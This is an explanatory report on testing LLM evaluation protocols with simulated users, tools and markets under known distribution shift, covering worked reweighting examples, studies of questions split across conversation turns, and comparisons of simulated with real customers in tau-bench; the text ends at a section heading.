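# Using Simulators to Test LLM Evaluations Under Known Distribution Shift

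## How a simulator can test an evaluation

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text and, once a developer connects them to tools, can also take actions such as looking up an order, changing a booking or editing a file. Companies and governments decide which models to buy, release or restrict partly based on evaluations, which score a model's behaviour on a set of tasks. Those tasks come from one population of users, requests and tools, but the model is then used with a different one. For example, a customer-service model may be evaluated on carefully worded questions and then mostly serve people who type four words and add details only when prompted.

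It is hard to tell from real use how much such a difference matters, because users, tasks and tools all change together and nobody knows what score a perfect evaluation would have given. A simulator, meaning a program that stands in for users, tools or a whole market, avoids both problems. The researcher can change one condition, hold the others fixed, and work out the right answer. This tests the evaluation rather than the model, by checking whether it still gives the right score, ranking of models or release decision after the users change.

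### The protocol and the two populations

An evaluation protocol is the whole procedure that turns model behaviour into a score, ranking or decision: the tasks, users, tools, scoring and statistics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), made up of nine countries and the European Union, defines a protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". Under this guide, a protocol should have external validity, meaning that it should reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it still has to work out what a score means for users unlike those in the test.

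The benchmark distribution is the mix of users, tasks and conditions from which the test interactions come. The deployment distribution is the mix that the model meets in real use, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Good statistics on the benchmark do not remove this shift. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the fixed set of test questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two, but models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and customers may ask other kinds, so an evaluator can end up with a narrow confidence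 interval around the score for the wrong population.

### An interaction as a sequence

To change one condition and hold the rest still, a researcher needs to know what the parts are. An interaction between a model, a user and a set of tools has four: the opening request, the model's replies, the user's responses and the environment's responses. The environment means the tools, databases and files that the model acts on, with the rules by which they respond. The probability of a complete interaction is then a product:

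P(interaction) = P(opening request) × [for every turn: P(model's reply, given the history) × P(environment's response, given the history and the reply) × P(user's response, given all of that)]

Recent work on agents (models that act through tools over many steps) uses similar formulas. *BACAM* (2026) multiplies the probability of the initial observation by the probabilities of the model's choice and the environment's response at each step. *EAU* (2026) separates the user from the tools because, in its set-up, a tool call always returns the same result from the same state, while a simulated user may answer the same question differently each time. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, the user also has tools. For example, the agent may enable roaming on a phone line on the company's side, which changes what the user's phone can do.

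A score is a function of the finished interaction, and a model's true performance under given conditions is its average score over all the interactions that the formula generates. Only the replies belong to the model. Everything else in the formula can shift without anyone touching the model:

- The opening requests can change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) built 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar request sets out of real users' prompts to study this.
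- The user's responses can change, for instance from people who volunteer their order number to people who give it only when asked.
- The environment's responses can change, as when a live service times out where the test version always answered. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) makes this point about StableToolBench, a benchmark that substitutes cached or simulated responses for live services: its score does not measure success with the live ones.

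The scoring rule is not part of the formula, but it can shift too. Suppose one evaluator counts a refund as a success when the correct amount leaves the account, and another also requires the model to have explained the refund policy. The same transcripts then receive different scores, even though the users, tools and model behaved the same way.

A change in the user's responses also changes the model's later replies, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. If the user becomes terser, the same model writes different replies, which draw different responses in turn. Rescoring old transcripts misses these changes, but a simulator can capture them by rerunning the conversation from the point of change.

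### Changes of mix and changes of success rate

Shifts also differ in what they change. A covariate shift changes how often each kind of case occurs, but not how hard it is. A concept shift changes the success rate within a kind of case, or what counts as success. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) measures the two separately. It varies the mix of cases while holding the success rates fixed, then does the reverse.

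Cai and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was trained in West Virginia and was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Part of such a drop may arise because Maryland has more people whose employment was already hard to predict, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data helps. Part may arise because people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new data or better descriptions of the people. Part may also come from groups that are rare in West Virginia, which calls for surveying them. Cai and colleagues can compare accuracy only on the kinds of people found in both states. Where two populations do not overlap, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is not well defined.

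Whether a shift is classed as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the evaluator recorded. An influx of terse users is a covariate shift if the benchmark records whether each user was terse. If it records only the topic of the request, the same influx looks like a concept shift, because the model does worse on billing questions even though they are as common as before. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors and changes in user behaviour among the causes of a changed relationship between cases and outcomes. A simulator helps here because the researcher assigned each user's type and can always look it up.

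The timing of a shift also matters. A user can be curt from the first message, a condition fixed before the interaction, or turn curt after the model's second clarifying question, a change made during it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test suite for simulated robot arms, formalises this distinction. A static shift stays fixed throughout an attempt, while a runtime intervention begins when a trigger computed from the history so far sets it off. The criterion for success is the same in both. A model's performance under one kind of shift does not reliably predict its performance under the other. One robot model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the receptacle stood in an unfamiliar place from the outset and in 29.2% when it moved mid-task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts under the static shift and 60.8% under the runtime intervention.

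Triggers of this sort complicate comparisons between models because the researcher can apply the same rule to every model but cannot hold constant whether it is triggered. A model that asks few questions may never make the simulated user curt, while another may do so in every conversation.

### The stress test, step by step

Statisticians have long tested their methods in this way. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, counted 199 articles with at least one simulation study among 264 research articles in a single volume of the journal *Statistics in Medicine*. The attraction is that whoever generates the data knows the truth behind it, and so can see how far a method lands from it. Morris and colleagues ask researchers to plan such studies by stating the aim, the mechanism that generates the data, the quantity to estimate, the methods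 under test and the measures of performance. For an evaluation protocol the plan becomes:

1. State what the protocol is supposed to deliver: a score, a ranking of models, or a decision such as "release if success exceeds 65%".
2. Choose one part of the interaction and a dial that shifts it by a known amount, with zero meaning benchmark conditions.
3. Run the protocol on benchmark data exactly as an evaluator would, with no view of the shifted conditions beyond what an evaluator would really have.
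4. Compute true performance under the shifted conditions, either from the success rates the researcher set or by running enough simulated interactions that chance hardly matters. This is the ground truth.
5. Record the difference between the estimated and the true score, whether any pair of models came out in the wrong order, and whether the decision was wrong.
6. Turn the dial further and repeat, noting where each error begins.

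*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) has a dial of this kind. At zero, its simulated populations differ only in their mix of cases. Above zero, the link between cases and outcomes changes too, and the simulation records how often each estimator's interval contains the true value. To isolate that second change, the simulation gives the estimators perfect weights for the mix. No real evaluator has perfect weights, so a protocol that passes with them has passed an easier test than it will face in use. Morris and colleagues warn against failing to separate the information used to generate the data from the information available to the estimator.

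They also recommend varying several factors together where practical, because two shifts that are harmless alone may cause harm together. They defend using wildly unrealistic conditions when the aim is to find out where a method fails.

### Two models and two kinds of user

In an invented example, model A succeeds with 90% of users who give full details and 40% of terse users, while model B succeeds with 80% and 60%. If 90% of the benchmark's users give full details, A scores higher, with 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85 against B's 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.78. In deployment, only 40% of users give full details, so A's true performance is 0.60 and B's is 0.68. An evaluator who chose A based on the benchmark would therefore have chosen the worse model for deployment.

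With a share *q* of detailed users, A's performance is 0.4 + 0.5*q* and B's is 0.6 + 0.2*q*, so they perform equally at *q* = 2/3. As the share falls from 90%, the score errors start growing immediately, faster for A than for B, but the ranking stays correct until the share reaches two thirds and is wrong below that. If release requires a performance of at least 65%, A should no longer be released once the share drops below one half. One protocol under one shift can therefore be wrong about the score but right about the ranking and the release decision. Rankings of actual models can also reverse. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the robot model FastWAM beat another, π0.5, by 97.8% to 93.3% under ordinary conditions but lost by 70.1% to 73.8% when conditions changed mid-task.

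Reweighting corrects the estimates in the invented example. The evaluator multiplies each benchmark result by the ratio of that user type's share in deployment to its share in the benchmark. This ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for detailed users and 0.6/0.1, or 6, for terse ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 conversations, A succeeds in 810 with detailed users and 40 with terse ones. The weighted total is 360 + 240 = 600, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct success rate of 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.68 for B.

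The estimate is now less precise because 60% of its weight rests on 100 conversations. If we test the two models on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.042. The true difference is 0.08, so A would come out ahead by chance about 3% of the time.

If the benchmark has no terse users, reweighting fails because their weight would be 0.6 divided by zero and there are no results to multiply by it. The evaluator can conclude only that A's performance in deployment lies between 0.36 and 0.96 and B's between 0.32 and 0.92, depending on how well each performs with terse users. Testing a larger number of detailed users would not narrow these ranges.

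An evaluator who simulates the missing users can still pick the wrong model if the simulated users behave unrealistically. Suppose a user simulator (a language model or set of rules that plays the human side) makes terse users a little too cooperative, so that A succeeds with 55% of them instead of 40%, while B's rate is correct. At the deployment mix, A now scores 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.69 and B scores 0.68, so the evaluator again picks the wrong model despite having the right mix of users.

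| Share of detailed users | A, true | B, true | A, in the flattering simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.865 |
| 67% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The simulator moves the crossing point from two thirds to one third, so it ranks the models in the wrong order for any deployment between those points. If it had overstated both models' performance by 15 points, B would still have led, 0.77 to 0.69, because only error that favours one model over another can change a ranking.

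Market research faces the same confusion between who the users are and how they respond. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, split the error of a simulated consumer panel into a part from simulating the wrong people and a part from simulating the right people's responses wrongly. Reweighting corrects the forecast if a panel has too many young urban shoppers, but if those simulated shoppers are also keener to buy than real ones, reweighting leaves that error in place and can even enlarge it. In the two-model case, the flattering responses add only 1.5 points to A's score at the benchmark mix, because terse users are rare there, but they add 9 points after weighting to the deployment mix. Tigre and Souto therefore require human answers to the question at hand before anyone trusts a panel, and simulated customers do differ from real ones. In the two-model case,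 a hundred conversations between A and real terse users would estimate its success rate to within about ten points, enough to cast serious doubt on the 55% figure.

### Errors over many turns

So far each conversation has had a single success rate, but most conversations have several turns, and small differences in accuracy per turn compound. Suppose a model handles each turn correctly with probability *p*, turns are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The model then completes *t* turns with probability *p* to the power *t*. A model that gets 98% of turns right completes ten turns about 82% of the time, while one that gets 95% right does so about 60% of the time. A shift that lowers single-turn accuracy from 98% to 95% therefore lowers the ten-turn success rate by about 22 points, and a benchmark with shorter conversations than deployment will understate the effect.

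In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same assumptions to derive the length at which success falls to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), or about 34 turns at 98% and 14 at 95%. They then show that the assumptions do not hold. They gave models a list of words with number values and asked for a running total, one word per turn, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, they varied the share of mistakes in the conversation history. More mistakes in the history led to more mistakes later, beyond the effect of length alone. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

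That experiment is a small stress test, since the researchers set the share of mistakes. Evidence from ordinary runs is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by GPT-4 in a coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks cause more failed edits, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that performance decays faster than the formula predicts. On tasks four times as long, for example, Qwen3 30B scored 22.2%, against a prediction of about 33%. But all ten models averaged 50.5% on those tasks, above the roughly 34% that the same formula predicts from their average on short tasks.

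When tasks differ in difficulty, a model's average success rate per turn can give a misleading estimate of how many tasks it will complete. Suppose a model gets 99% of turns right on easy tasks and 91% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average is 95% per turn, which implies that it would complete about 60% of ten-turn tasks. It actually completes about 65%, because the conversations still going well after many turns are mostly the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this argument about Toby Ord's proposal that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length. Ord later concluded that the rate falls as a task proceeds, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. In a simulator, a researcher can separate the two explanations by rerunning one task many times. Until someone has done this, *p* to the power *t* is a baseline for comparison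 rather than a forecast of how many tasks a model will complete.

### Useful without being faithful

The flattering simulator raises the question of why any simulated result should be trusted, since a 15-point error in one kind of user can reverse a ranking and no simulated user is exact. The best-known answer comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or articles to show. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) presented *RECSIM*, a platform for building artificial users, and wrote that their goal was "not to create a 'perfect' simulator". They did not expect anyone to deploy what a recommender learned inside it.

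*RecSim*, the announcement of the platform (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), argues that a record of past recommendations does not show how people would have responded to different ones, and that live experiments take time and can annoy real users. A researcher instead builds simple simulated users who share one trait with real people, such as interests that the software cannot observe, and leaves out the rest. The announcement describes this as ordinary scientific abstraction, because ignoring some behaviour lets a researcher study the behaviour of interest.

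In one of the platform's case studies, Ie and colleagues compared a "greedy" recommender, which was given the average user's tastes and always catered to them, with one that learned by trial and error (a basic form of Q-learning). When users' interests in particular topics had a weak influence on their choices, users clicked 9.59% of the greedy system's recommendations and 8.24% of the Q-learning system's. When those interests had a strong influence, the Q-learning system did better, with 20.16% clicked against 17.56%. The experiment establishes that the better system depends on how strongly topics matter to users, so a comparison made with one sort of user cannot show which system is better for another. There is no reason to expect the same percentages on a real video site. The platform also lets a researcher train a recommender on users who choose in one way and test it on users who choose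 in another.

Ie and colleagues defended the simulator as a place to develop and compare recommenders, but their argument also supports two kinds of conclusion about evaluation protocols. First, a protocol that picks the wrong model under conditions the researcher specified is not reliable in general, however artificial those conditions are. Second, a simulator can show what follows from stated assumptions. For example, if A really succeeds with 40% of terse users and B with 60%, their ranking flips when two thirds of users are terse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Ie and colleagues for the same purpose and describes its own simulated market as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions.

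The argument does not justify a numerical estimate for the real world. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* cautions against treating the failure rate in a stress test as the risk in operation, because the researcher chose the scenarios and nobody has measured how often they occur. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because it covers only the shifts that someone thought to try.

Anyone can build a simulator in which a given protocol fails, and the two-model case was built to produce a reversal. But the reversal depends on the share of terse users and each model's success rate with them. A company can estimate the share from its own records and the success rates from a modest trial with real people. If it finds that four users in five give full details, the arithmetic behind the reversal is still correct, but it doesn't describe that company's deployment.

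## Benchmark questions split across several turns

The simplest shift to build changes only when the user supplies the details of the task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split questions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user send one piece per message. The correct answer stays the same, so a fall in the score should come from how the model received the information. This tests the usual protocol, in which an evaluator puts the whole question into a single message and treats the score as a guide to how the model will do in conversation.

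### Cutting up a question

Laban and colleagues call each piece a shard. A language model first splits the instruction into the smallest units of information it can find, and the researchers drop any instruction that yields fewer than three. The model then puts the unit that states the overall goal first and rewrites the others as remarks a person might make in a chat. The shards after the first have to work in any order.

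To check that splitting the questions hadn't lost information, the researchers ran each question ten times in each of three forms: its original wording, a bulleted list of its shards, and the same list with every shard after the first shuffled. They kept a question only if both lists scored at least 80% as high as the original. Two of the researchers then read every surviving set of shards and edited or rejected it. This left around 100 questions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools ("Actions"), solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

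The 80% rule removes questions that models answer much worse after rewording. If someone splits the questions in a new benchmark without such a filter, rewording may lower scores more than it does in this study.

### One maths problem, turn by turn

One of the maths problems is split into six shards. The first is the question of how many calories Andrew's pastries contain in total. The other five give the facts needed to answer it: he made 200 mini cinnamon rolls, he made 300 mini blueberry muffins, a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, a normal roll has 600 calories, and a normal muffin has 450. The answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000.

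Four components run the conversation around the model under test. The user simulator, a small language model (GPT-4o-mini), holds all the shards and chooses which to reveal next, rephrasing it to suit the conversation. It may reveal at most one per turn, and the tested model isn't told that more information is coming. The simulator's instructions describe a lazy user in a hurry who never asks questions or repeats a shard. A classifier, also GPT-4o-mini, sorts each reply from the tested model into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. If the reply is an attempt, an extractor copies out the answer and a scorer from the original benchmark marks it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

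Laban and colleagues show a conversation in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, attempted this problem. Asked only for the total calories, the model made up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimated the calories in each. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls, it added them to the list at an invented 85 calories apiece, and it then added the muffins at 120. When told that mini pastries have a third of the calories, it revised the entry for the imaginary croissant. By the end it had calculated both real subtotals correctly, 40,000 for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but its last reply gave only the muffin subtotal. The classifier counted all six replies as attempts, and none was correct, so the conversation scored zero.

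### Five ways to deliver the same information

Laban and colleagues compare five conditions. The table includes the average scores of two OpenAI models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original question in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the shards as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
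| Sharded | At most one new shard per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then a message restating everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

GPT-4o's scores on the full and concatenated versions differ by 2.1 points. Both versions give the model everything at once, so this difference isolates the effect of rewording. Its scores on the concatenated and sharded versions differ by 31.8 points, which isolates the effect of turn-by-turn delivery.

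Recap's last message gives the model the same information as the concatenated condition, also all in one place, but the model also sees the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than in the concatenated condition. Recap would be hard to use in a product because it requires identifying which message is the last. Snowball avoids that problem but recovers only 18% of the gap between full and sharded for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini.

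### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

The same model can succeed in one run of a conversation and fail in the next, so Laban and colleagues ran each question ten times per condition. From the scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ of the *N* runs, each between 0 and 100, they compute three quantities for each question and average them over all questions:

- Average performance: *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *N*
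- Aptitude: *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: *U* = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model performs in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap in performance between its good runs and its bad ones.

The main experiment tested 15 models on six tasks in the full, concatenated and sharded conditions, with more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in shards. Concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so rewording explains little of the drop. Aptitude fell by 15%, from about 76 to 65, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 to 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th percentile from 70 to 20.

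These two measures are hard to separate on pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it then solves the problem in only six runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. A model that becomes moderately worse at every problem will therefore appear unreliable, with hardly any loss of aptitude.

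The average drop is quoted both as 39% and as 25 points, and the two figures are different averages. The 39% is a relative drop. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divide the sharded score by the full score, then average these ratios over tasks and over models, which gives 61%. Tasks with low scores count as much as any other, so Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 7.6 to 3.4 on summaries counts as a loss of more than half. The 25-point drop is from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of only 28%. The paper gives no averaging rule for this figure, and a plain average of the published scores over all models and tasks instead falls from about 67 to 40.

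### Whether the benchmark still picks the right model

The models' average scores over the six tasks put them in mostly the same order with sharded questions as with full ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-4.1 by 78 to 76 with full questions and trails it by 49 to 47 with sharded ones, a small change in their relative scores.

The ranking of models on a single task can change a great deal. On Actions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 95.4 to 82.9 with full questions but loses by 33.3 to 45.5 with sharded ones. A company choosing a model to call software tools in conversation would have good reason to distrust the single-message ranking.

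Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the shift, as a stress test needs to do. They took 31 questions with eight shards each and merged the shards into one to eight pieces without changing the content. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when everything came in one message, 49 when it came in two and 71 when it came in eight. Most of the increase therefore came with the first split, although these questions were unusually complicated and reliability might fall more gradually on simpler ones.

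### Errors in the simulator and credit for the best attempt

A simulator that broke its own rules could cause a drop by itself, for instance if the simulated user never mentioned the muffins. Laban and colleagues checked for such errors by reading simulated conversations from four of the tasks. The user revealed exactly one complete shard in 96% of turns and fitted it properly to the conversation in 98%. The classifier was right about 95% of replies, and the extractor succeeded in 97% of cases. Some errors were corrected later, so about 98% of conversations were valid overall. Errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of conversations, far too few to explain a 39% drop.

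The scoring favours the sharded condition. A model that answers after every message there gets several attempts and is scored on its best one, while in the full condition it gets only one attempt. A lucky guess on the second turn therefore counts as a success, even though a real user would have no scorer to identify the right answer. Scoring only the final answer would presumably make the drop larger.

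The inspection shows that the simulated user follows its instructions, but not whether real people behave that way. Laban and colleagues treat the simulation "strictly as a probe of LLM behavior, not user behavior". They nevertheless expect the drop to be larger with real people, who misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or never supply a vital detail. Real people also do helpful things that this user rarely or never does, such as objecting to a wrong assumption, repeating a requirement or pasting everything into a fresh message. It is hard to tell from the simulation alone which effect is larger.

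The effect in real use also depends on how many people give details piecemeal. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat and did so only 34% of the time. If everyone else behaved like the simulated user, the average score would be 0.34 × 67 + 0.66 × 40, or about 49. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because someone who leaves out one minor detail is easier to help than someone who reveals a single fact per message.

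### Newer models

Later models show much the same drop as those in the original experiment, which date from 2025 or earlier. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the four pass-or-fail tasks and found that GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, from 94.7% to 60.8%. They had put the shards into a logical order, so a jumbled sequence of facts did not cause the drop.

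In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the same questions and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They scored only the final reply. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% on complete questions to 55.4% on questions spread over several turns.

Coding is the exception, with GPT-5.6 Luna dropping only from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. On database queries, Luna fell from 94% to 43% and Sonnet 5 from 94% to 42%. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on sharded database queries, although they differed widely in size and in their results on other tasks. This clustering suggests that something about these conversations limits scores, perhaps an unstated convention about what the final query should return. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

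### When the model also searches for documents

Many deployed systems search for documents before they answer, and splitting a question across turns can also make that search fail. If the system searches only for the user's latest message, such as "it was based on the 2010 census", it will not find much. Handa and Azad studied this problem in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), using 1.5 million simulated conversations. They took 750 questions that require facts from more than one document, split each across several turns, and combined ten language models with seven retrieval methods and a no-retrieval condition. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

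Accuracy fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. Without retrieval, accuracy on the same questions fell by 17%. The losses with retrieval are much smaller than 39%, but the tasks, models and scoring differ, so the comparison does not show that retrieval protects against the effect.

HippoRAG2, a method that links passages in a graph, was the best retriever with full questions, scoring 50.6. It lost the most points with sharded questions, 6.8 when the search used the whole history and 9.9 when it used the latest message, but still came first in both cases. The order changed among the lower-ranked retrievers. With full questions, a standard method that compares passages by meaning scored 45.4 and ToG-2, another graph method, scored 44.4. With sharded questions and a search that used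 the whole history, ToG-2 led by 40.7 to 39.4.

Handa and Azad used the concatenated condition to separate the effect of rewording from that of turn-by-turn delivery, and their result is very different from that of Laban and colleagues. Averaged over the seven retrievers, with the whole history as the search query, rewording lowers the score by about 5.8 points and turn-by-turn delivery raises it by 0.6. The keyword-matching method BM25 loses 11.7 points to rewording and then regains 5.2, because every new turn is another chance to find the right passage. But delivery can still do harm that repeated searching hides in the average. When the system found all the supporting passages both for the full question and in the sharded conversation, the sharded answers still scored 11.6 points lower.

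Three of the seven retrievers first use a language model to extract names or keywords from the query, and rewording lowers their scores by less than three points. When the search used only a final message restating the question, these three recovered between 92% and 123% of the loss, while the other four recovered between 7% and 39%.

### Unreliable models or misunderstood users

Laban and colleagues describe models that make a mistake early in a conversation and do not recover. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first tried to answer during the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of that gap may arise because the problems models answer early differ from those they answer late, but all 15 models scored lower when they first tried to answer in the opening fifth than in the last. Reducing randomness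 did not help much, as GPT-4o's unreliability stayed at about 30 points even with the randomness setting at zero for both the user and the model.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to a misunderstanding between the user and the model. They consider an early guess reasonable for a model whose training rewarded helpfulness. The simulated user then ignores the wrong guess and supplies another fact, which the model treats as approval. They conclude that larger models and better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the user's messages omit information the model needs.

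To support this, they placed a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the average score rose from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 for full questions. A system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation reached only 56.5, so simple forgetting is an unlikely cause.

The two accounts conflict less than Liu and colleagues suggest. Laban and colleagues measure unreliability as the spread of scores, and misread intentions could well cause that spread. The claim that information is missing is harder to accept. It is true in the early turns, but by the end of a normal sharded conversation the user has said everything, and models do nearly as well with a list of the same shards as with the original question. The recap condition is also evidence against the claim, because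 GPT-4o still scored well below its concatenated score after one message restated every requirement. This suggests that its own earlier replies influenced the result.

The mediator's success is inconclusive because the mediator both clarifies the request and gives the assistant a fresh start without the earlier wrong answers. Its rules came from failed and successful attempts at five questions per task with the same simulated user. One rule was that a user who has not approved a solution is dissatisfied with it. That is true of the simulated user, whose conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, but a real person who moves on to the next detail may be happy with the answer so far.

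### Users who change their minds

In all these conversations, the user's requirements stay fixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues added users who reconsider. In one example, a customer is buying four bags for a correct total of $300. Partway through, the customer suggests buying two instead, then either drops the idea, leaving the total at $300, or confirms it, making the total $150. In another condition, the user sends two extra messages that only clarify the existing requirement.

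The extra clarification alone lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%. Accuracy was 49.9% when the user confirmed a change and 47.4% when the user rejected one. The lower accuracy after a rejected change is more surprising, because the right answer is the same as if the user had never raised the idea. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or outdated value.

A suggested change that is then rejected lowers accuracy even within a single message. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when one message contained the complete question, the suggestion and its rejection, compared with 8.1 points over several turns. A benchmark could therefore test for this weakness with single messages. Splitting up the question lowers accuracy by a further 36.3 points.

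### Whether training repairs the problem

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to handle sharded questions. They began with example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for what is missing, and answers only when it has everything. Each model then processed the same problem twice, once with all the shards listed in one message and once as a conversation that included the model's own replies. The training pushed the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the final answer in the conversation towards those it assigned in the single-message version.

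On new maths problems, the trained models reached between 92% and 100% of their original concatenated scores. Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 61.2 to 82.4 in sharded conversations, compared with its original concatenated score of 89.4. This is good evidence that the models already had the ability before training, and it undermines the argument that training cannot close the gap.

It is less certain whether the models learned to handle conversations in general. Training and testing used the same sharding procedure and the same kind of simulated user. That user keeps supplying details until none are left, so a model loses nothing by waiting to answer. A real customer who has asked a question twice and received only requests for more information may leave. The scoring does not account for this risk, because it credits the best answer whenever it arrives.

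The improvement may extend beyond maths. After training on maths, the models also did far better on database queries, where Phi-4 rose from 38.5 to 82.2, and on Actions. But this took an extra round of training on 96 to 201 database examples and 45 to 67 Actions examples, which taught the models the expected form of the final answer. The large gain on database queries fits the suspicion that part of the original drop there came from a convention the models couldn't have known.

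Chen, Wu and Leskovec also tested a user who gives false values and later corrects them. The trained Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as with the cooperative user on the same problems, so it had learned to do more than accumulate what the user says. This was a preliminary test of one model, and the user did eventually correct the false values. On current evidence, the training adapts a model to users who eventually give all the information, and it may generalize somewhat further. To test how far it generalizes, a researcher could keep the trained model fixed and change the user, for instance to one who leaves after two clarifying questions or to a user model trained on human conversations.

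## Simulated customers compared with real people

The experiments with split questions showed how models respond to one kind of simulated user, but not how they would have done with people. Two groups of researchers have since tested this for customer service by replacing the simulated customer in a benchmark with people and keeping the rest of the test the same.

### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created that benchmark, *τ-bench*, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task combines four things:

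- an instruction that describes the customer and what they want, which the agent never sees
- a user simulator, originally GPT-4, that reads the instruction and writes the customer's messages, without seeing what the agent does with its tools
- an agent with tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a policy it must follow
- an automatic check of the final database and of what the agent told the customer

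In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64", and otherwise it scores zero.

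This check works only if each instruction has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4-turbo agent, looked at the tasks it rarely or never completed, and reworded ambiguous instructions.

Replacing the simulator with a person changes the user's opening request and replies. The agent, tools, policy, tasks and scoring rule stay the same, so any difference in success beyond chance comes from how the user behaves. This difference in success is the benchmark's sim-to-real gap.

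However, the people in these studies are also playing a part, since they read the same kind of instruction as the simulator and have no real product to return. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing six simulators with 351 sessions from real users, though it relies on an automated judge to infer how satisfied those users were.

### Participants in four countries

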